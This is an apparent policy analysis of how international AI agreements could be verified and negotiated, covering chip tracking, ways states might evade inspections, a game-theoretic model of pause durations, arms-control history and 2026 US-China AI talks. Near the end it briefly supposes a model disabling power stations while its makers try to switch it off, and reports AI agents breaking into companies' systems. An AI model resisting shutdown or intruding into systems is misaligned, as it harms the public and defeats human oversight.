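*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the available methods and assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade them. The last column gives the paper's estimates of the development time each method still needed.

| Method | What it detects or prevents | How a state might evade it | Time needed |
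|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip production and ownership | New chips that never reach a declared site | Smuggling | Under a year |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that have moved | Copying a chip's secret key to another device | 2–4 years |
| Satellite images | Large data centres and chip factories | Small or disguised buildings | Under a year |
| Analysis of power use | Large, steady loads | Using a site that already draws a lot of power | Usable now |
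| Counting chips on site | Missing or extra chips | Moving chips between visits | Under a year |
| Re-running part of the declared work | False records | Hiding work in spare capacity | 1–5 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large training runs | Training methods that send less data | Under a year |
| Tamper-proof monitors beside each chip | Forbidden work | Secret flaws in the monitor | 2–5 years |
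| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any secret project | Few, loyal or frightened staff | Under a year |

Many of the methods that are nearly ready require a government to let foreigners into its data centres. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often make up for missing technology, so an agreement wouldn't have to wait for better chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) still listed monitoring chip use among the methods that need significant research.

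### New chips and declared chips

New chips are the easiest to control because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. This makes the draft treaty's plan to track new chips realistic. A secret factory for leading chips is not feasible today, and if tracking failed, governments could halt production.

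Servers in known places could also verify a chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheat could delay the reply but not speed it up. However, a state that extracted the chip's secret key could leave a small device at the declared site to answer for it, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attempt to extract the key.

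Inspectors at a declared data centre need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Power use alone is a weak guide, because a state could make training look like ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower. Limiting the speed of connections between chips looks more promising. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to it. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, whereas a long written answer is a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with only slow connections between groups. They would need to check the cables and network equipment but not the code. The limits might also block legitimate work with video, and new training methods that send less data could make the limits ineffective.

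Inspectors could learn more by repeating parts of the training. The operator would save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would re-run randomly chosen stretches to see whether they got the same result. If an operator had falsified 5% of the stretches, inspectors who re-ran 60 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified stretch. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator who falsely claimed to be repeating calculations could use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations for a secret run five times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

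### Hidden data centres and older chips

A state might leave some of its chips out of the declaration it makes when it joins. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A state that hid 100,000 chips would need only half a percent of the world's stock.

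Satellites can find a big data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. A steady 10-megawatt load in electricity records could be a data centre, but it could also be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The table compares how visible a hidden site is with how quickly it could break two proposed limits, assuming that 16 Nvidia H100 chips take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

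| H100 chips | What is visible if nobody disguises the site | Time to 10²⁴ (draft treaty) | Time to 10²⁷ (Forethought's joint project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large industrial site | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 1 day | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

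The draft treaty's limit is very hard to enforce against a state that already has hidden chips. Inspectors would have months to find a project that broke the higher limit, although Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might manage to hide even 100,000 chips. Inspectors gain some advantage over time, because hidden chips wear out and a state could not easily replace them if inspectors were tracking new ones.

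### Spies and whistleblowers

Governments would have to rely on people to find sites that satellites can't identify. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. He suggests offering whistleblowers' families asylum and paying rewards like those from American financial regulators, which have totaled more than $2 billion since 2010.

This view has some historical support, though detection can depend heavily on luck. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) recounts that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. Outsiders learned of it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

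Large projects are more likely to leak. If each of 200 employees has a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 employees, it is 18%. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects may become more dangerous, and they will need fewer people, so whistleblowers may be less likely to expose them.

### Research that needs few chips

Finding every large data centre would not stop people from discovering better training methods. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100 chips. Under the draft treaty, anyone could own 16 of these chips without declaring them.

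Better methods make hidden chips more useful. At the rate of progress assumed in the draft treaty, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, and the cooling equipment for 370 chips would not stand out. The treaty's ban on research would keep satellite monitoring useful for longer, but the ban is also the hardest part of the treaty to check.

Scher lists 28 ways to check for secret research, including undercover operations and resident auditors. One of the most useful would be to review all training in declared data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could still make discoveries on a few chips, but it could not use them on the largest computers without being detected. Ideas that work in small experiments also often fail at scale, so the group would eventually want more chips. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would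 cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level.

AI systems that can do research would make the ban much harder to enforce. Human experts are scarce and have colleagues who might report them, whereas anyone with a capable model and some hidden chips could run many copies of it. Inspectors could screen what people ask models to do in declared data centres but not in hidden ones, so Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

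### How long the honest side has

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates how quickly a government would have to catch a rival cheating on an agreement to pause. He models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's existing work. It has less left to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

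This response window shrinks during the pause even though neither side's AI improves. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, a secret programme that starts one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts two years in catches up in 5.7.

The agreement itself is a game. The leader proposes how much monitoring each country will pay for, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, each country then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. When monitoring exposes a lone cheat in time, the other country can restart, which puts both back in the race. Each country ranks the possible outcomes in the same order:

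| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond in time (T) | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries would race. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to strategic control, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and development subtracts 0.8. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

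From these numbers Gan works out how long an agreement can last:

1. If monitoring catches a cheat in time with probability *p*, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*. This is no more than 2.5 if *p* is at least 32%.
2. Let monitoring expose a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and let the response window be *w* months. Then *p* = 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *mw* must be at least 0.383.
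3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing. Neither country will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27 = 0.0556, or one discovery every 18 months on average.
4. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months.

After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower needs less than 6.9 months to catch up. From then on, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's value to either country.

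Deterring cheating is much easier than reliably catching it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, but the prospect of losing the gains from cooperation deters the countries from trying. To catch 90% of secret advances within the initial 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. A government that believes a rival's breakout would end its independence might not accept the lower level of monitoring.

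### What moves the date, and what it means for Plan A

The cost of monitoring has the largest effect on how long the agreement lasts. Halving it keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, close to the end of the three-year pause in Gan's example, while doubling it rules out any agreement from the start. The agreement ends sooner, in month 10.9, if either computing power doubles every three months instead of six or the leader needs two months to restart. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5. Gan has no evidence for the values he gives survival and control, so the mechanism is more reliable than any of the dates.

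More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost no agreement would work. The threat to restart must also be believable. Under the much higher risks in Gan's takeoff model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would at first rather let the follower overtake it than race. The agreement therefore doesn't hold until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and it lasts only until month 10.4.

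Gan presents this as a test that Plan A's five-year pause has to pass, but he does not say whether it would. His formula for equally capable rivals gives a rough answer. If a breakout becomes decisive after progress that would take 12 months at the start of the pause, a secret programme could make that much progress in about 17 days with one month of the pause left. To deter it, monitoring would have to cost about a twelfth of what Gan assumes. A government that needed a month to restart its laboratories would be too late, however good the monitoring was.

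This result could be too pessimistic for Plan A, for two reasons. First, Plan A puts each side's newest computers where the other can destroy them, and destroying them would be a faster response than restarting a race. Second, it puts the growing stock of chips in inspected data centres. Gan's window shrinks because the cheat can use ever more computing power, which a project limited to chips hidden before the agreement could not do. Such a project would still benefit from better methods, and would benefit more under Plan A than under the draft treaty, because Plan A publishes nearly all research.

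In Gan's example, the pause also begins when AI can first automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts. Secret research starting from that level might go much faster. Plan A would probably fail Gan's test if a secret project could use a large share of its country's chips undetected, and might pass if inspectors controlled nearly all of them.

### What inspectors might learn

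Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Governments may worry more about the secrets it exposes, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. The monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions. If monitoring exposed no other secrets, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could accept as much monitoring as necessary.

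Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the office responsible for hiding them also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Giving inspectors full access might have convinced Washington that he had no weapons, but it would also have shown his enemies how to reach him. He obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

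The agreements that succeeded usually limited things that outsiders could see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how few supplies it had. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem of inspections revealing too much in their agreement on medium-range missiles by using a sensor at a factory gate. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

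In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon. AI lies somewhere between these cases. A large data centre is as visible as a silo, but its chips may serve hospitals and an intelligence agency on the same day. A register of chip locations would also give an enemy a list of targets.

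Daley adds that better analysis can make an agreement harder to reach. Reports that seem harmless one at a time might together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or when its computers fail, and a rival could store them until it had an AI able to extract more. A government that fears this will release less information, which will make its rival less sure that it is complying and allow opponents of the agreement to demand further inspections. Daley compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The resulting treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting.

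Katzke and Futerman think the conflict between openness and security will probably prevent arms control for AI in general. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because states that expect a race to be ruinous should accept some loss of secrecy to avoid it.

### Checking without seeing

Under several proposals, inspectors could learn whether a state was complying without seeing its models or data. A data centre that both sides trusted could repeat part of a training run and report only whether the records were true, or an AI could read all of a laboratory's code and report only violations. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not built a hidden flaw into the system, and that nobody could trick the AI inspector.

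The hardware is not ready for this either. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on chips that can run code both sides have approved while keeping the data private. In 2024, the version on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

Slow links between groups of chips may be the closest equivalent to the missile sensor, because inspectors can check them without reading any code. The conflict between openness and security therefore seems manageable for a limit on large training runs. It is much worse for a ban on research, because inspectors can't tell from cables or electricity meters what idea an experiment is testing. Governments that want a research ban would have to trust an AI inspector or let foreigners read some of their most valuable secrets.

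### Trials that would change the assessment

The estimate that satellites can reliably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. A government could test this by hiding clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips around the country and asking independent teams to find them. If the teams regularly found the 1,000-chip clusters within a few weeks, the draft treaty's training limit would look far more enforceable. If they missed the 10,000-chip clusters, governments would have to choose a much higher limit or rely on informants.

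An audit of chip manufacturers' and dealers' sales records would show how large a hidden project could be. Reducing the number of untraced chips from a million to 20,000 would remove much of the worry about chips bought before an agreement.

Well-funded engineers could test the limits on declared chips by trying to train a large model across groups of chips connected by slow links. Repeated failure with the newest methods would be good evidence that the limits work. A team could test how serious a threat small-scale research poses by spending a year with 16 chips and the best available AI model, trying to reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. A threefold reduction would mean that a treaty could not safely exempt such small clusters.

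Daley wants to test both what monitoring can detect and what secrets it would expose. To test the second, analysts could study several months of a laboratory's monitoring reports and try to work out what it was building. He wants the two sides to develop shared evidence before their negotiating positions harden, as an international group of scientists did for nuclear tests. That group worked for two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty adopted many of its ideas, so tests for AI would have to go much faster.

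Governments could also rehearse their response. Organisers would plant a fake violation and measure how long inspectors took to find it, how long officials argued about whether it was real, and how long a laboratory needed to restart. In Gan's example, even a one-month delay in restarting moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

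## Will governments make and keep an agreement?

Better inspections would make an agreement safer to sign, but governments might still refuse to sign it or later withdraw. The closest precedent is the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

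### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Between those tests, Russell, von Neumann and others wanted to exploit the American monopoly. Russell hoped that a threat of war would make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

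President Truman did neither. He had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves expected the monopoly to last for up to 20 years, and in 1948 the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Truman's restraint is only weak evidence that the first owner of a superintelligence would hold back, because nine bombs were not a decisive strategic advantage. The mistaken forecasts may be more relevant, because a government that overestimates its lead sees little need to bargain and has less to offer by the time it discovers the mistake.

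### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous atomic plants itself. They did not think inspectors could police national atomic programmes, because the same plants can make fuel for reactors and material for bombs. Under their proposal, any such plant outside the authority would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have plants too. MacAskill's plan to put half of a joint project's computing power outside the United States has a similar purpose.

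The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. He also wanted to keep the veto.

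Each government had proposed an order in which the other took the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. If the United States then backed out, it would keep its monopoly and have detailed knowledge of Soviet industry. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

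The Soviet government had other reasons to refuse. America's friends would have had a majority in the new authority, and without a veto Moscow could not have stopped them from voting to punish it. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he may not have wanted a deal on any terms. The United States did little to reassure him. In the summer of 1946 it tested two more bombs in the Pacific, and Congress passed the law that cut off even Britain. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

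In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) drew lessons about AI from this episode. They found that a dangerous new technology can win wide support for radical schemes, but that the support may be shallow or cynical, since officials can safely back a generous offer they expect the other side to reject. They also concluded that secrecy can do harm, that technical experts need political skill to be influential, and that governments are more likely to muddle through than to follow a grand strategy. They did not think failure was inevitable, but they warned that cooperation has its own risks.

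The disagreement over who should go first would return with AI. A pause today would leave American companies with the best models, so China might see it as a way to make the American lead permanent. If the United States shared those models first to reassure China, it would give up its lead before knowing whether China would comply. But the lead is now some months, compared with four years in 1946, which should make either order easier to accept.

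### The missile limits of 1972

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting them and an interim agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers.

Three things had changed or become clearer. The Soviet Union had caught up, with about 1,600 land-based launchers to America's 1,054, so a freeze would no longer keep it behind. Satellites could count missile silos, so neither country had to admit inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Each side also had so many weapons that hiding a few more would have gained it little, as with the later cuts that Aschenbrenner described.

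The interim agreement covered what satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries later added thousands. An AI agreement that limited only large data centres might likewise push developers towards better algorithms.

Two such agreements lasted about three decades. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defence in 2002, and the 1987 agreement on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Three decades would be long enough for Plan A, but perhaps not for a halt that has to last until researchers have solved alignment.

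AI meets the first of the three conditions fairly well, since the leading American and Chinese developers are months apart. It meets the second only for large sites. Whether it meets the third depends on the speed of the takeoff.

### American and Chinese talks from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the result was disappointing partly because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to the aisafetychina newsletter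 article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The American AI model Claude Mythos helped to restart the talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to organisations that wanted to repair their systems. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, none of them Chinese. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Beijing first suspected hype, or an excuse to shut China out. It then began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. This small-scale case of exclusive use made the Chinese government keener to talk.

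Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May and agreed that their governments would discuss AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks for the United States, said the purpose was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and aisafetychina reports that he ranked the plan among the summit's three most important achievements. But the White House's own summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI, though it covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft. The official confirmation came from Beijing two days later, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

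Bessent thought talks might begin within four to eight weeks. The two governments formally established the dialogue in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum received less attention than the AI channel but may do as much to prevent a war over a data centre.

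In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

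### What each government says it agreed to

The two governments issued separate statements in September, which use different names for what they agreed. The White House statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says they established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The White House said that both sides had accepted the new term, but *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and never uses "super intelligence". The two statements otherwise match closely, and both describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

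The difference over the November meeting is more important. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention military operations. Xi had also made the general point about human control in September, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The leaders may have agreed on something more specific in private, or Bessent may have given Xi's general statement a more precise meaning than Xi intended.

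| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | The same | One military use |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange of views on "SI", next by November | Exchange of views on "AI", next in November | Nothing |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Nothing |
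| Testing methods, November 2026 | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Xi wants more communication on safety risks | Nothing |
| Military operations, November 2026 | Humans take part in every major one | AI stays under human control | Some military uses, if China confirms it |

None of these commitments limits the development of AI. A company in either country could train a superintelligence without breaking any of them. Neither government has promised to cap computing power, delay training runs, admit inspectors or share control of AI.

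Even the limits on military use are loose. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each of 300 targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Bessent also did not explain what counts as a major operation. The incident channel is just as vague. It is unclear which incidents count, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kind of notification each side would owe the other. If an American laboratory's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington might treat it as a police matter while Beijing expected to be notified.

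### Whether talks like these can lead to limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, but they think the dialogue should not seek limits for now. Neither side would make its behaviour depend on the other's, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because each government already wanted to keep humans in control of the weapons and negotiated only over when and how to announce it.

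Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, wants the two governments to define red lines for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that this is too ambitious until the two sides trust each other more.

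Parallel action without a treaty is probably enough for the first year of talks. A Chinese engineer who learns a better way to detect a deceptive model will use it whatever the Americans do, so sharing it needs no treaty. But parallel action works only for measures that each side would want on its own, and a government that slows down alone may lose the race. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, each will at some point have to make its restraint conditional on the other's. Technical meetings could prepare for such an agreement by producing shared tests and a list of contacts, but they could also become a substitute for it.

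Chinese experts who favour cooperation attach conditions to it. aisafetychina quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods but rejects "being folded passively" into rules that Washington wrote alone. She also opposes using safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises on AI accidents. These are not official positions, but they suggest that a proposal like Baruch's, which the leading country designed and the other was expected to accept, would get a similar reception in Beijing today.

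### American opposition to global rules

Trump has given little sign that he wants the talks to produce limits. Before the September summit, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

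Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good, though people had to manage its bad elements carefully. Accounts of his next sentence differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed any "globalist" regulation. "Globalist" fits Kratsios's language better, and would leave room for national rules and perhaps for a bargain with China alone. In either version, Trump would not accept the new international agency with power over American laboratories that the draft treaty requires.

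Bessent has said that the United States can hold these talks because it is ahead. In November he added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that this competition would not affect the understanding on military use. His argument makes sense for an exchange of safety methods, since a country that is confident of staying ahead can be generous with them. But it would be a poor basis for an agreement on development, because if the talks depend on one side staying ahead, the other has to accept being permanently behind, as the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946. The chip restrictions that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting would have reminded Xi that China was being asked to accept this.

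The next test is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. One of the summit's three themes includes "supporting super intelligence" but does not mention restraining it, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the rest of the agenda. Trade will also take up time the two leaders could spend on AI, since they still have to complete a set of tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January.

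### The United Nations, Chinese-led bodies and other countries

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The other is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first two meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel. Neither body can limit what anyone builds, but the panel could be useful if the great powers ever needed a neutral judgement on whether an alignment method worked.

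In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. It mainly promises developing countries wider access to AI, which appeals to governments that fear exclusion by American firms. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The international network of government AI safety institutes that began in November 2024 left China out, and G7 members have discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. If China and the United States each gather their own partners, the two groups could end up with separate rules and no way to check each other.

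Other countries can help bring about an agreement between the United States and China. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control parts of the chip supply that neither power can quickly replace, and they could make some sales depend on inspections. This would be a serious risk because each depends on the United States for its security, so they would probably have to act together. Countries without chip factories can hide computing clusters to test whether inspectors find them, host joint experiments, or draft a treaty before the great powers are ready to sign one. Ireland did similar early work on nuclear weapons. It proposed a UN resolution against their spread in 1958 and won unanimous support for a version of it in 1961, and the superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

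Governments could take a smaller step now. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to join the American and Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and then working out in more detail what human control requires. This would not slow AI development, but it would give governments some practice in turning a statement into rules.

### What could make governments more willing

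A serious incident might quickly change governments' minds. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Mythos had a similar but smaller effect in April. The agreement on an incident channel followed a summer in which American companies' AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

However, governments would draw different lessons from different incidents. Hiroshima showed the advantage of having the bomb, and Stalin responded by trying to get one. If an American model disabled an enemy's air defences in an afternoon, Chinese generals would want one too. But if the model disabled power stations in both America and China while its makers tried to switch it off, both governments would have a reason to stop building such models. Even then, they would have to agree on what had happened. Xiao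 warns that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, which could start a war before anyone could negotiate.

A narrowing lead could also make an agreement easier to reach. In 1972 the superpowers limited their missiles once neither expected to stay far ahead, and a freeze between equals doesn't humiliate anyone. If Chinese models matched the best American ones for a year despite the chip restrictions, Washington would find it harder to believe that it could win safely, and Beijing would have more to bargain with. But the leader might race harder when it felt the rival catching up. The models of racing discussed earlier suggest that close competitors take the most risks when they have no agreement, so the period just before parity may be the best time to negotiate, but also the time when failed talks would be most dangerous.

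Public opinion in the United States favours caution. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for that position, and people who hold this opinion may not vote on it. Zaidi and Dafoe found that the public could push governments to cooperate on atomic energy but was often badly informed and easy to manipulate. China's government does not face elections, so it would feel this pressure less directly.

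American domestic politics has become less predictable since the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the changing mood in Washington and the new chip restrictions among the threats to better relations with China. Some members of Congress want a ban on superintelligence, as the Sanders-Casar bill shows, while others want to cut China off from more technology. Someone could support both, but it would be hard to negotiate a ban with China while cutting off its access to technology. Lee sees similar divisions in Beijing, where security officials who distrust American chips are arguing with others who want faster growth.

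A formal treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can avoid that by making an agreement on his own authority, but the next president can then abandon it just as easily. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and in Plan A the United States and China make their deal that year. If each new American administration had a one-in-five chance of withdrawing, an agreement would have only a 33% chance of surviving five of them. Inspectors, shared facilities and companies that had built their business around the rules would improve those odds by making it harder to leave.

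### Signs of a serious agreement

So far, both governments have accepted only commitments that cost them almost nothing. Better evidence of willingness would include:

- China's foreign ministry publishing the commitment on military operations in its own words.
- A joint definition of an AI incident, followed by a government using the channel to report an embarrassing failure by one of its own laboratories.
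- A visit by each side's technical experts to a data centre in the other country, even if they only counted chips.
- A short pause on training models above an agreed size, with both governments free to resume if the other cheated.

The last of these, a three-month pause, would be the most informative. It would do little for safety by itself, but it would be the first time either government had asked its companies to give something up because the other had done the same. It would also show whether officials could agree on who goes first, which Baruch and Gromyko failed to do.
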